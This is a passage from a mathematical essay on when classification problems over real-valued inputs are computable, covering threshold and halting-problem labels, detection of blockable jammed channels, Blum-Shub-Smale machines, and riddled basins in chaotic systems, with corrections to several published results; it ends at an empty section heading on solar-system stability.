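Widening whole numbers into intervals matters for linking discrete problems to real-valued ones. In an appendix, Boche and colleagues state that a set of natural numbers is semi-decidable exactly when the same set, viewed as a set of real numbers, is a union of open balls that an algorithm can list. That can't be right as printed, because every open ball on the real line contains fractions, so no non-empty set of whole numbers is a union of open balls. The statement becomes true if we replace each n in the set with the interval from n - 1/4 to n + 1/4. An algorithm that lists the members of the set can also list these intervals. Conversely, given a list of balls that fill the intervals, a procedure can accept n as soon as one of the balls contains it.

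### What the distance between classes determines

The distance between two classes is the largest number d such that no member of one class is closer than d to a member of the other. According to Proposition 3.5 of Boche and colleagues, a classifier is not computable on the computable inputs if two of its classes are at distance 0. The halting labels show that a positive distance between classes is not enough to make a classifier computable.

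This is false as printed, and the threshold problem without the input 0.5 was already a counterexample. In a similar one, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 have label 1, the numbers strictly between 1 and 2 have label 2, and the number 1 is not in the domain. The classes are at distance 0, but comparing the input with 1 always gives an answer because the input never equals 1.

A second counterexample removes no points from the domain, which is all real numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Every number has label 1 except the non-computable number h/2, which has label 2. The distance between the classes is 0, because numbers of class 1 lie arbitrarily close to h/2. But the proposition concerns only computable inputs, which all have label 1, so a program that always prints 1 is correct on all of them.

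The error seems to come from the step before the proposition. Boche and colleagues observe that a computable classifier on a connected domain must be constant, and conclude that the classes must be separated "to a certain degree". In the proposition, they take this to mean a positive distance. But removing a single point is enough to separate two classes, and it leaves the distance between them at 0. The proposition already appears in their 2024 preprint. *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) restates it as a theorem, concluding that all classes must be "strictly separated" and referring to the same observations for the proof. Boche and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction.

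The repair is to require a jump at a computable input, meaning that the domain contains a computable input with computable inputs of another label arbitrarily close to it. Neither counterexample meets this condition, because the labels in the first change at 1, which is outside the domain, and those in the second change at a non-computable number.

The repaired condition is sufficient for non-computability but not necessary. The halting labels are non-computable but have no jump anywhere. The threshold h/2 also produces no jump at any computable input, although no machine can decide whether a given computable number is below or above h/2.

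When the distance between two classes is 0, no fixed precision is enough for all inputs, provided that computable members of the two classes come arbitrarily close to each other. In the first counterexample, a correct machine may have to read further the closer the input is to 1. When the classes are the numbers between 0 and 1 and those between 2 and 3, the second member of the input sequence is always precise enough. The distance between classes determines how precisely a machine may have to read the input, but these four problems show that whether it can then work out the label is a separate matter.

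| Distance between the classes | Computable | Not computable |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0, 1) has label 1 and (2, 3) has label 2 | The halting labels |
| Zero | (0, 1) has label 1 and (1, 2) has label 2 | Numbers from 0 to 1, "high" if at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise |

On a bounded domain, a positive distance between classes is enough to make the classifier computable. Suppose, for example, that all inputs lie between 0 and 100 and that different classes are at least 1/2 apart. A machine can read the third member of the name, which lies within 1/8 of the input, and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/8, which adds an error of at most 1/16. Two inputs that lead to the same multiple are at most 3/8 apart, so they have the same label. The machine therefore needs only a table with about 800 entries, one for each multiple. Such a table exists even if nobody knows how to fill it in, and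 a program that contains it computes the classifier. The same method works for inputs with many coordinates, though the table grows very quickly with the number of coordinates. A finite table also covers digital images with finitely many pixel values.

This argument doesn't apply to the halting labels because their domain is unbounded. We can move them to a bounded domain, but only by giving up the fixed gap. For n = 0, 1, 2, ..., we center the n-th interval at 2^-n and extend it by 2^-n/8 on either side. The intervals don't overlap, and they all lie between 0 and 9/8. The ground truth is still continuous on this domain, and its value at 2^-n still encodes whether program n halts, so it is not computable. But the gaps between intervals shrink towards 0 and both labels occur infinitely often, so the distance between the classes is now 0.

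### High accuracy without an algorithm

A program can have almost perfect average accuracy on a non-computable problem. Suppose that inputs arrive at random in the intervals around 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability 1/2 for the interval around 0 and half as much for each following interval. A program could contain a table with the correct labels of the first 20 intervals and answer 2 on all the others. It can be wrong only on an input beyond the first 20 intervals, which has probability 2^-20, slightly less than one in a million. With 30 labels, the probability of error is below one in a billion.

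A correct table exists for every length, so some program meets any accuracy target short of perfection. But no algorithm produces the tables for every length. Otherwise, we could find out whether program n halts by requesting a table with n + 1 entries and reading the last one. The same limit applies to classifiers that don't use tables. A computable classifier gives the same label throughout an interval, so if it is wrong at n, it is wrong with probability at least 2^-(n+1). If an algorithm could produce a classifier for every accuracy target, we could request one with an error below 2^-(n+1). That classifier would have to be correct at n, so running it there would solve the halting problem.

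Every algorithm that computes a classifier on this domain is also wrong on infinitely many intervals. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that is always right.

A more natural classifier runs program n for at most T steps. It answers 1 if the program stops within that time and 2 if it doesn't, so it is wrong only on programs that stop later. As T increases, the error probability falls towards 0, but no algorithm can compute a sufficient T for every accuracy target. An input has label 1 with probability h/2, and the error probability is half the difference between h and the sum of 2^-i over the programs that stop within T steps. An algorithm that found a suitable T for every target would therefore produce a name of h, which is impossible because h is not computable.

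The threshold problem is much easier in this respect. Boche and colleagues mention recursive approximability, from a 2006 paper by M. W. Parker, which requires one algorithm that takes a number n, always halts, and is wrong only on a set of inputs with measure below 2^-n. Suppose that all numbers from 0 to 1 are equally likely and the threshold is 0.5. An algorithm can read member n + 2 of the name and compare it with 0.5. It can be wrong only if the input lies within 2^-(n+2) of the threshold, which has probability at most 2^-(n+1). The threshold problem therefore meets the requirement even though it is non-computable, while the halting labels fail it under the probabilities above.

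With enough labelled examples, a learning algorithm can make its average error as small as desired, although no algorithm can meet every accuracy target without them. One such learner memorises the labels of the intervals in its training data and answers 2 everywhere else. After m random examples, the probability that the next input falls in an interval it has not seen is about 1.44/m on average, or roughly 0.14 per cent for 1,000 examples. The examples help because they supply labels that no single algorithm could have generated for all intervals. Whoever prepares the training data has to obtain those labels in some other way, one program at a time.

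Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, separates three properties of a problem that discussions of machine learning often conflate: whether a given class of functions contains a correct labelling function, whether a machine computes it, and whether a learner can find a good approximation from data. Zhao gives the example of the set of halting programs, which has a correct labelling function that no machine computes. Zhao also notes that in the standard theory of learning from random examples, the learner's output only has to be close to the correct labelling and need not decide every case.

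However, Zhao also places the halting problem at the lowest of five levels of feedback, where "No data helps". That claim is too strong for the setting above, in which data helps a great deal. Even without labelled examples, running a program provides feedback if it stops, which resembles the one-sided evidence that Zhao assigns to a higher level.

The memorising learner's success depends on the probabilities. It does well in the first setting because half of all inputs concern program 0 and more than 99.9 per cent concern the first ten programs. If the first million intervals were equally likely, 1,000 examples would cover at most 0.1 per cent of the inputs, and the learner would answer 2 on all the rest without any evidence. The standard theory requires the number of examples to be sufficient for every probability distribution, and this learner cannot meet that requirement.

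## Detecting whether a jammer can block a communication channel

Radio engineers face a problem similar to the mathematical examples of threshold labels and halting labels. A jammer is a transmitter that tries to disrupt other people's communication. Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Communication Systems*, asked whether an algorithm can tell from a channel's description whether a jammer could block all communication over it. They call this detecting a denial-of-service attack, but the algorithm would only have to label the channel "blockable" or "safe", without examining received signals or looking for an active jammer.

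### When a jammer can imitate the sender

In the model, the sender, the jammer and the receiver each have a finite set of symbols. Whenever the sender transmits x, the jammer transmits s, and the receiver gets y with probability W(y|x,s). Engineers call this an arbitrarily varying channel, because the jammer may choose a different s each time. With two sender symbols, two jammer symbols and three receiver symbols, 12 probabilities describe the channel completely, and the vector of these 12 real numbers is the input to the classification problem.

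The sender protects a message by encoding it as a long sequence of symbols, called a codeword. The capacity of the channel is the highest rate, in bits per transmitted symbol, at which long enough codewords make the probability of error as small as desired. A channel is blockable if its capacity is 0. Whether it is blockable can depend on what the jammer knows. A jammer with partial knowledge knows the rules for encoding and decoding, while one with full knowledge also knows the message.

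For partial knowledge, Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan proved in 1988 that the capacity is 0 exactly when the channel is symmetrizable. This means that there are probabilities U(s|x), with which the jammer picks s when it imitates a sender transmitting x, such that for all x, x' and y

sum over s of W(y|x,s) × U(s|x') = sum over s of W(y|x',s) × U(s|x).

The left side is the probability of y when the sender transmits x and the jammer imitates x', and the right side is the probability of y when the sender transmits x' and the jammer imitates x. If the two are always equal, the jammer can pick a codeword at random and imitate it symbol by symbol. The receiver then can't tell which of the two codewords came from the sender, so with many possible messages it is wrong about half the time or more. If the channel is not symmetrizable, its capacity is always positive and equals the lowest capacity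 that the jammer can force by drawing every s at random from one fixed distribution.

### A small channel near the boundary

Suppose the sender and the jammer each transmit a bit and the receiver gets their sum, with one exception that depends on a number d between 0 and 1.

| | Jammer transmits 0 | Jammer transmits 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender transmits 0 | Receiver gets 0 | Receiver gets 1 |
| Sender transmits 1 | Receiver gets 2 with probability d, otherwise 1 | Receiver gets 2 |

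If d = 0, both jammers can block the channel. A jammer with full knowledge transmits the opposite of every bit, so the receiver gets only 1s. A jammer with partial knowledge transmits a random codeword, so the receiver gets the sum of two codewords and cannot tell who transmitted which.

If d is positive, neither jammer can block the channel. The sender can repeat each bit n times. The receiver never gets a 2 when the bit is 0, but when the bit is 1, each repetition produces a 2 with probability at least d, whatever the jammer does. The receiver decodes 1 if it gets at least one 2 and 0 otherwise, so its probability of error is at most (1 - d)^n. With d = 0.01, 459 repetitions bring this below 1 per cent. Adding an ordinary error-correcting code on top of the repetitions then makes the error as small as desired at a fixed positive rate.

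The capacity is close to 1/2 bit per symbol for small positive d, but it jumps to 0 at d = 0. When d is tiny, a jammer with partial knowledge does about the most damage by flipping a fair coin for every s. The receiver then gets a 0 or a 2 half the time, which reveals the sender's bit, and otherwise gets a 1, which reveals almost nothing. Because of the jump at d = 0, no algorithm can compute the capacity either.

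Close to the boundary, the label "safe" may have little practical use. Suppose d is one in a billion, codewords have 1,000 symbols, and the jammer transmits the opposite of every bit. The chance that the receiver gets even one 2 is at most one in a million, so it nearly always gets 1,000 ones and has to guess the message. The channel still counts as safe, but only because codewords could be billions of symbols long.

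### What an algorithm can confirm

Boche, Schaefer and Poor prove that no Turing machine can decide which channels are blockable, whether the jammer has partial or full knowledge. The small channel gives a short proof of both results. If such a machine existed, a program could take any d from 0 to 1, write down the channel's 12 probabilities and run the machine on them. The program would then compute a classifier on an interval that gives one label at 0 and another everywhere else. This is impossible because every computable classifier on an interval is constant. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Message Transmission and ACK/NACK Feedback*, the same researchers extend the result to every non-trivial classification of channels by their physical description. This is expected, since averaging the probabilities of two channels gives another channel, so a line segment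 of channels connects any two.

The 2020 paper also shows that the safe channels are semi-decidable for both jammers. The reason can be seen from F, a measure that *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (Seitz and Nötzel, 2025) uses for partial knowledge. Each jamming strategy and pair of sender symbols gives a sum, over all y, of the absolute differences between the two sides of the symmetrizability condition. F is the smallest value to which the jammer can reduce the largest of these sums over all pairs. It is 0 exactly when the channel is symmetrizable, and in the small channel it equals 2d. An algorithm can approximate F to any precision, so it can confirm that a channel is safe by confirming that F is positive.

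Whether an algorithm can ever confirm that a channel is blockable depends on the numbers of symbols. Three output probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. When the sender transmits 0, a jammer with two symbols can produce any point on a certain line segment in this triangle, and when the sender transmits 1, any point on another segment. The channel is blockable, by either jammer, exactly when the segments meet. In the small channel with d = 0, they meet only at a shared end point, and any positive d separates them. But if two segments cross at a point inside both, they still cross after a small enough change in the probabilities, so an algorithm can confirm that the channel is blockable from a good enough approximation. An algorithm that checks for both crossings and gaps fails only on channels where the segments meet without crossing, which have zero total volume.

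With four receiver symbols, the segments lie in a tetrahedron. If two segments in space meet, even the slightest shift will usually separate them. Every blockable channel of this size therefore has safe channels arbitrarily close to it, so no algorithm that is always right can confirm even one blockable channel from all of its names. The same is true of singular matrices.

Seitz and Nötzel estimate how common symmetrizable channels are by counting equations and unknowns. For X sender symbols, Y receiver symbols and S jammer symbols, they expect almost no channel to be symmetrizable if S - 1 is less than (X - 1)Y/2. In an experiment with X = Y = 4 and 10,000 random channels per setting, the first symmetrizable ones appeared at S = 7, as this formula predicts. However, the formula counts one equation too many for each pair of sender symbols, because the probabilities on both sides add up to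 1. The bound should be (X - 1)(Y - 1)/2. For channels of the size above, with X = S = 2 and Y = 3, the original formula predicts that almost none are symmetrizable, but 2/9 of them are if we pick the four end points of the segments uniformly at random in the triangle. These points form a convex quadrilateral with probability 2/3, and the segments are then its diagonals with probability 1/3. For X = Y = 4, the corrected bound allows symmetrizable channels from S = 6, but at S = 6 they may be too rare to appear among 10,000 samples.

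### Allowing for a margin

Detectors have finite precision, so Seitz and Nötzel propose asking only whether F is at most some positive ε. They state that this problem is computable and give a linear program that solves it in polynomial time, but this is not quite right for real-valued probabilities. In the small channel, F is at most ε when d is at most ε/2, so the test still compares a real number with a threshold. The linear program gives exact answers if every probability is a fraction written out in full, but then it can also decide whether F is exactly 0.

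A comparison with a tolerance ε does work. The algorithm approximates F to within ε/2 and outputs "safe" if the result exceeds ε/2, and "doubtful" otherwise. "Safe" is always correct, but "doubtful" means only that F is at most ε. Some safe channels are therefore labelled "doubtful", but a channel with a tiny F may be useless at any practical codeword length, as the example with one in a billion shows.

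The computation needed to solve the linear program rises steeply with the number of jammer symbols, and a real jammer can choose from a continuous range of signals. Seitz and Nötzel therefore limit the jammer's energy, so that a finite grid of signals approximates everything the jammer can do. The number of grid points grows in proportion to the energy limit. They also model an optical fibre in which sender and jammer use the same six signals. Exact symmetrization occurred only when none of the sender's light reached the receiver or when sender and jammer contributed the same energy to the output.

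Another remedy is to change the communication system. Boche, Schaefer and Poor show that common randomness, meaning random numbers that the sender and receiver share but the jammer doesn't know, protects against these attacks. The sender and receiver can use these numbers to choose the code, so the jammer no longer knows what a plausible codeword looks like. In the small channel, this keeps the capacity at 1/2 bit per symbol even when d = 0, so the capacity no longer jumps there.

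### A machine that stores real numbers exactly

All these results assume that the machine reads approximations. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a different model in 1989. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine is an idealised computer that stores, adds and multiplies real numbers exactly, and compares any two in one step. Its program is a finite flow chart with nodes for input, computation, branching, moving along the memory tape, and output. The machine receives the number x itself instead of a name of x, so a single branching node can decide whether x is at least 0.5. For a matrix, the machine computes the determinant and compares it with 0. For the small channel, it compares d with 0.

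For channels in general, the machine also has to account for the infinitely many strategies U that a jammer could try. *Real Number Signal Processing Can Detect Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2021) presented a first version of the solution, and *On the Need of Neuromorphic Twins to Detect Denial-of-Service Attacks on Communication Networks* (Boche, Schaefer and colleagues, 2022) extended it. The solution squares all the differences between the two sides of the symmetrizability condition and adds them up. The result is a polynomial in the probabilities W and U that equals 0 exactly when U symmetrizes the channel. A method by the logician Alfred Tarski turns the statement "some U makes this polynomial 0" into finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities that involve only W. The machine evaluates the polynomials in these conditions and compares the results with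 0.

The same approach works when the jammer has full knowledge and when the sender and jammer have power limits. If the jammer has exactly the minimum power that a symmetrizing strategy requires, it is an open question, unrelated to computation, whether the jammer can block the channel.

A Turing machine can carry out Tarski's elimination of U, because the polynomials here have whole-number coefficients. It cannot do the last step, which is to determine whether a polynomial is exactly 0 at a point given only through approximations. The two machines differ only in this test for equality, as they do for the threshold 0.5. The 2022 paper instead attributes the contrast to the elimination itself, which it claims Turing machines cannot carry out.

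Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Inverse problems are solvable on real number signal processing hardware*, find a similar contrast for inverse problems, in which one reconstructs an object, such as a medical image, from fewer measurements than unknowns. A standard method, basis pursuit, looks for the reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the measurements to within an error ε. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can do this for all measurement set-ups of a given size. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can do it for every real-valued set-up and every positive ε, although the number of steps in the paper's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

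Complex numbers, which are common in magnetic resonance imaging, are a problem even for this machine, because computing their absolute values involves a square root. Along any path through the flow chart, the machine can only form ratios of polynomials in its input, and no such ratio equals the square root of x throughout an interval. Boche and colleagues avoid the square root by adding the absolute values of the real and imaginary parts instead. A Turing machine can approximate the square root to any precision, so neither machine can compute everything the other can.

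### The Mandelbrot set

Blum-Shub-Smale machines, which do exact arithmetic on real numbers, also cannot decide some well-known sets. The Mandelbrot set consists of the complex numbers c for which a sequence stays bounded when it starts at 0 and each later term is the square of the previous term plus c. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can confirm that c lies outside the set by computing terms until one has absolute value greater than 2. But Blum and Smale proved in the early 1990s that no such machine decides membership for every c.

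The proof uses the dimension of the set's boundary. Each path through the flow chart applies finitely many polynomial tests, and there are countably many paths. A set that the machine decides is therefore a union of countably many pieces whose edges are points or polynomial curves. If the Mandelbrot set were such a union, these edges would cover its boundary, which would then have dimension at most 1. But Mitsuhiro Shishikura had shown that the boundary has fractal dimension 2.

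Some sets with smooth boundaries, like some fractals, cannot be decided by a Blum-Shub-Smale machine. One example is the set of points (x, y) with y at least e^x. A polynomial curve meets the graph of e^x in only finitely many points, so countably many such curves cannot cover the graph, and no Blum-Shub-Smale machine can decide the set. The machine can decide the problems about thresholds, singular matrices and jammers because polynomials describe the boundaries between their labels.

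### Whether a device could compare real numbers exactly

The 2022 paper proposes neuromorphic hardware, which is modeled on biological nerve cells, for detecting blockable channels. It calls the Blum-Shub-Smale machine a suitable model for neuromorphic processors and cites progress at IBM, Intel and Samsung, but concedes that it is unclear whether current technology can process arbitrary real numbers. Two later papers that Boche wrote with other colleagues are more cautious. In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok acknowledge that no mathematical model of analog computing is generally accepted, and say the decisive question is whether the theoretical benefits can become practical ones. Their 2025 paper on inverse problems states that no device corresponding to the Blum-Shub-Smale machine exists, that the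 model is not appropriate for judging current analog hardware, and that the effects of noise still need to be evaluated.

The paper defends the model as a test of what idealised analog hardware could achieve, and considers a problem the model cannot solve unlikely to be solvable on any future analog device. The square root is a counterexample unless one allows approximate answers, as the paper suggests in that case. But if approximate answers are enough, an ordinary computer can also handle jammers by tolerant comparison.

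Existing chips give the proposal little support. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, two of the best-known neuromorphic processors, are digital circuits, so a Turing machine can simulate them. Analog circuits store values as voltages or currents, but not exactly. At room temperature, thermal noise shifts the voltage on a capacitor of one picofarad, a typical size on a chip, by about 64 millionths of a volt. A range of one volt then holds about 14 bits of information. Cooling the circuit helps only up to a point, because charge comes in whole electrons and one volt on this capacitor corresponds to about six million of them. Comparators also take longer to settle when their two input voltages are closer together, much as a machine that reads approximations takes longer near a threshold.

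Even if someone builds an exact machine, it will also need exact inputs. Earlier studies gave Blum-Shub-Smale machines only approximations of the data in inverse problems and found the same non-computability as for Turing machines. Boche and colleagues object that this ignores the machine's main strength, storing real numbers without error. They are right that using approximate inputs changes the mathematical problem. But the argument that a machine must answer after finitely many approximations doesn't depend on how the machine processes them, so it also applies to an exact machine with approximate inputs.

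The version with approximations is the realistic one for jamming, because engineers have to estimate the transition probabilities from measurements. In the small channel, they could transmit a million 1s with the jammer's input held at 0. If no 2 arrives, they can be 95 per cent confident that d is below about three in a million. More transmissions would lower this bound, but no finite number could show that d is exactly 0.

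## Predicting which final state a chaotic system reaches

At the threshold 0.5, a careful machine fails to answer for only one input. In some mechanical systems, every input lies on the boundary between two labels. The input is an object's initial position and velocity, and the label is the final state it approaches.

### A particle with two wells

In *The End of Classical Determinism*, Sommerer (1995) builds such a system in stages, starting with a particle of mass 1 that moves along a line. Its potential energy at position x is (1 - x²)², which gives two wells, with lowest points at x = -1 and x = 1, separated by a hump of height 1 at x = 0. Friction slows the particle, so it almost always comes to rest at the bottom of a well. Each of these resting states is an attractor, a set of states that the motion never leaves and that a positive fraction of all starting states approaches in the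 long run. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states, or starts, that lead to it. The classification problem is to label each start "left" or "right" according to its basin.

An algorithm can label almost every start here. It simulates the motion with error bounds, reads the start more precisely whenever the bounds become too wide, and tracks the particle's total energy, which friction can only reduce. Once the energy is certainly below 1, the particle can't cross the hump again, so the algorithm outputs the well the particle is in. It runs forever only if the particle creeps towards the top of the hump without getting over it or falling back. The starts that lead to this form a curve with zero area in the plane of positions and velocities.

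In the second stage, a periodic force pushes the particle. At some strengths of the force the motion is chaotic, meaning that trajectories from nearly identical starts separate exponentially fast. The particle no longer comes to rest, but it still ends up in one of the wells and moves irregularly there forever, so there are again two attractors and two labels. The distance between neighbouring trajectories grows roughly like e^(0.135t), where t is time, so knowing the start to eight decimal places lets us predict the motion for about 50 oscillations, and knowing it to 20 places lets us predict about 120.

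Chaos alone doesn't make the motion non-computable. A machine can compute the particle's position after 1,000 oscillations if it reads the starting point to roughly 170 decimal places. The label is different because it depends on the motion over unlimited time. Most starting points in this second stage are still easy to label. The boundary between the basins is a fractal, a shape with fine detail at every scale, but there are large areas on either side of it that each lead to only one attractor.

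To measure how hard the boundary makes prediction, Sommerer picks random pairs of starting points a distance ε apart and finds the fraction of pairs that go to different attractors. This fraction is roughly proportional to ε^α, where α is called the uncertainty exponent. In the first stage α is 1, so measuring the starting point ten times more precisely reduces the fraction by a factor of 10. In the second stage α is 0.85, and the same improvement reduces it by a factor of about 7.

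### Basins full of holes

In the third stage the particle moves in a plane. Its position r = (x, y) obeys the equation

r'' = -γr' - ∇V(r) + f sin(ωt) e

with the potential energy

V(x, y) = (1 - x²)² + s y²(x² - p) + k y⁴.

Here r' is the velocity and r'' the acceleration. The first term on the right is friction, the second pushes the particle downhill, and the third is the periodic force, which acts along e, the unit vector in the x direction. Sommerer uses γ = 0.632, f = 1.0688, ω = 2.2136, s = 20, p = 0.098 and k = 10.

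The potential doesn't change if we replace y by -y. A particle that starts on the line y = 0 without any sideways velocity therefore stays on the line and moves exactly as in the second stage. For a particle slightly off the line, the sideways force is about -40(x² - 0.098)y. This force pulls the particle back toward the line when |x| is greater than about 0.31 and pushes it further away when |x| is smaller. As x varies chaotically, the two effects alternate irregularly. According to Sommerer's calculation, the pull outweighs the push on average, and small distances from the line shrink roughly like e^(-0.012t). Typical particles near the line therefore settle onto one of the two attractors from the second stage. But the push can dominate for long enough to move even a particle very close to the line far away from it, and the particle may then settle in the other well.

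Sommerer's simulations color each starting point by the well in which the particle ends up. The colors are mixed everywhere, even next to the attractors, and they stay mixed when the picture is repeatedly magnified, down to a region about a hundredth of a unit across. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of each of its points contains a set of positive measure that belongs to another basin. Measure means length, area or volume, depending on the number of coordinates. Basins that riddle each other are called intermingled.

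Some definitions of an attractor rule this out. For instance, *Data-driven Identification of Attractors Using Machine Learning* (2025) requires an attractor to have an attracting neighbourhood, in which every starting point leads to the attractor. Neither chaotic set in Sommerer's third stage has such a neighbourhood. He uses a weaker definition, based on one by the mathematician John Milnor, which requires only that a positive fraction of all starting points lead to the attractor.

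The evidence that these basins are intermingled is numerical, and it depends on the sign of a small number, the sideways rate of -0.012. The article gives a second sideways rate of -0.644, which seems to be an error because the two rates must add up to -γ, or -0.632. It was probably meant to be -0.620, which wouldn't affect the conclusion. A larger concern is that no finite picture can distinguish riddled basins from basins with solid regions too small to see.

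There is a proof for a different system, a quadratic map of the plane, which is a rule that moves each point to a new point step by step. James Alexander was studying the map with a computer program when he noticed that two of its attractors appeared to cross. In *Intermingled Basins for the Triangle Map*, Alexander, Hunt and colleagues (1996) prove that the map has three attractors with intermingled basins for one value of its parameter, and that the result holds for a set of parameter values with positive measure. Riddled basins therefore exist mathematically, although the proof doesn't cover Sommerer's particle.

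### Why more digits never settle the label

A much simpler system shows how riddling works. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1 and a height y, which starts at 1/2. At each step, y doubles if x is at least 2/3 and halves otherwise, and then x becomes the fractional part of 3x. A starting value of x "escapes" if y ever reaches 1 and is "trapped" otherwise.

Taking the fractional part of 3x removes the first base-3 digit of x and moves the others forward. Each step therefore depends on the next digit of x, with a 2 doubling the height and a 0 or 1 halving it. If x is uniformly random, each step goes up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. Let c be the probability of ever getting one level above the current height. Either the first step goes up, or it goes down and the height then has to rise two levels, so c = 1/3 + (2/3)c². The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and c = 1/2 because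 the walk drifts downward. A point that starts at height 2^-d has to rise d levels to escape, which has probability 2^-d.

Half of all starts therefore escape and half are trapped. Suppose we have read the first million digits of a trapped start and the height is now 2^-d. Among all starts with the same first million digits, a fraction 2^-d will still escape. This fraction is usually minuscule but never 0, so we can never confirm from finitely many digits that a start is trapped. In this system only the trapped starts are riddled, since we can confirm an escape when it happens. In Sommerer's system a particle thrown out of one well can settle in either, so neither label can be confirmed.

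Sommerer estimates the uncertainty exponent of his third stage at about 0.01. To halve the uncertain fraction, we would have to measure the starting state 2^100 (about 10^30) times more precisely. If the first measurement was accurate to a millimetre, the second would have to be accurate to 10^-33 metres, which is far smaller than a proton (about 10^-15 metres across). In the first stage, where the boundary is a curve, measuring twice as precisely would be enough.

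In their 1996 paper *Intermingled basins of attraction: uncomputability in a simple physical system*, Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott claimed that such a system is uncomputable. The argument is that a computation that halts has used only finitely many digits of the starting point, and starting points in both basins share those digits. But this argument also applies to the threshold 0.5, so it doesn't show that riddled basins are worse than a threshold. To show that, we need a definition of computability that allows the failure at 0.5.

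### Algorithms that are right almost everywhere

In *Undecidability in Rn* (2003), the philosopher Matthew Parker proposes such a definition to make sense of Sommerer and Ott's claim. A set is decidable up to measure zero if some algorithm correctly determines membership for every input outside a set of measure zero. On the exceptional inputs, the algorithm may answer wrongly or run forever. If the input is drawn at random from a probability density, the algorithm is right with probability 1.

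Parker (2006), in *Three concepts of decidability for general subsets of uncountable spaces*, compares this notion with two others. One is Ker-I Ko's recursive approximability, in which the algorithm always halts and, for any chosen n, errs on a set of measure below 2^-n. The other is Wayne Myrvold's decidability ignoring boundaries, in which an algorithm answers correctly everywhere except on the set's boundary, where it never answers. All three notions require an oracle that can supply every real number. There are only countably many computable numbers, so they have measure zero, and an algorithm could fail on all of them and still be right almost everywhere.

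The set of numbers that are at least 0.5 satisfies all three, because the careful machine fails only at 0.5 and a tolerant comparison can have an arbitrarily narrow margin. Parker proves that the three notions are equivalent for any interval of non-zero length, and that they hold exactly when both end points are computable. A threshold at h/2, where h is the sum that encodes the halting problem, therefore fails all three. With an algorithm that labelled nearly every number correctly, we could approximate the threshold and so compute h.

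Intermingled basins are not decidable up to measure zero. Suppose an algorithm halts on some start and outputs "left". By the finite-reading argument, every start in some small ball around this one has a name that leads to the same output. A positive fraction of that ball belongs to the basin labelled "right", so the algorithm is wrong on a set of positive measure. If the algorithm never halts on any start, it fails everywhere. The same argument works inside any region, so restricting the starts to a narrow range doesn't help. Parker says that such basins seem to be "nowhere" decidable up to measure zero.

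Recursive approximability is a weaker requirement, and the system with the base-3 digits meets it. Given n, an algorithm can follow the height until it reaches 1 or falls to 2^-(n+2). It outputs "escapes" in the first case and "trapped" in the second. The answer "trapped" is wrong with probability at most 2^-(n+2). A few starting points take very long to reach either height, but the steps behave like tosses of a biased coin, so the algorithm can calculate a time limit that leaves only a negligible fraction of starting points undecided. Increasing n makes the measure of the errors as small as we like, but no algorithm can make it exactly zero.

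One could similarly simulate Sommerer's particle up to a time T and output the well it is in. If the particle eventually settles in one of the two wells from almost every start in the region, some T is long enough for each accuracy target. But a single algorithm has to calculate a suitable T from n. For the halting programs, no algorithm can do this, even though a suitable T always exists. Parker says only that "there is reason to believe" that riddled basins are recursively approximable.

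Even if they are, the precision of the input matters much more than at a threshold. With an uncertainty exponent of 0.01, each halving of the error requires about 100 more binary digits of the starting state, compared with one more at a threshold. A computer can easily read 100 more digits from an oracle, but a laboratory cannot measure even the first 100.

Parker's main example of the gap between the two notions is a set built from the interval from 0 to 1 by removing a piece of length 1/8 from its middle, then a piece of length 1/32 from the middle of each of the two remaining intervals, then a piece of length 1/128 from the middle of each of the next four, and so on forever. The removed pieces have a total length of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/4, so the remaining set has length 3/4. (Parker gives 1/2, apparently because he counts twice as many pieces at each stage as there are, but the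 proof needs only a positive length.) Every neighbourhood of a remaining point contains a whole removed piece, so an algorithm that ever outputs "in the set" is wrong on a set of positive length. The set therefore isn't decidable up to measure zero. But it is recursively approximable, because an algorithm can ignore the pieces removed after stage n, which have a total length of only 2^-(n+2).

With a different choice of lengths for the removed pieces, the remaining set is not recursively approximable either. Suppose an algorithm lists the halting programs k_1, k_2, k_3, ... as it discovers them, and the pieces removed at stage i have total length 2^(-k_i)/2. The remaining set then has length 1 - h/2, where h is the sum of 2^(-k_i) over all halting programs. If the set were recursively approximable, we could compute its length to any precision and so solve the halting problem. An algorithm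 can still confirm that a number lies in one of the removed pieces.

| Set | Decidable up to measure zero | Recursively approximable | Decidable ignoring boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that are at least 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers that are at least h/2 | No | No | No |
| Singular matrices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The set with holes, of length 3/4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The set with holes, of length 1 - h/2 | No | No | Yes |
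| One of two intermingled basins | No | Probably | Yes |

Some of the entries are weaker guarantees than they seem. The singular matrices have zero volume, so a program that calls every matrix invertible is right with probability 1, even though it never identifies a singular one. Parker calls this the "Nancy Reagan algorithm", after her slogan "Just Say No". The guarantee in the last column is even weaker for sets with large boundaries. Every point in the set of length 3/4 is a boundary point, so an algorithm that gives no answer on the boundary gives no answer on three quarters of the interval. With intermingled basins, the boundary is the whole space, so a program that never answers meets the definition.

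Parker proves that, for sets of real vectors with the usual measure, decidability up to measure zero implies recursive approximability, and that no other implication holds among the three notions. For a classifier, decidability up to measure zero means that a single program is right with probability 1, while recursive approximability means that a program has an adjustable error rate that can approach zero but need not reach it.

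### The stability of the solar system

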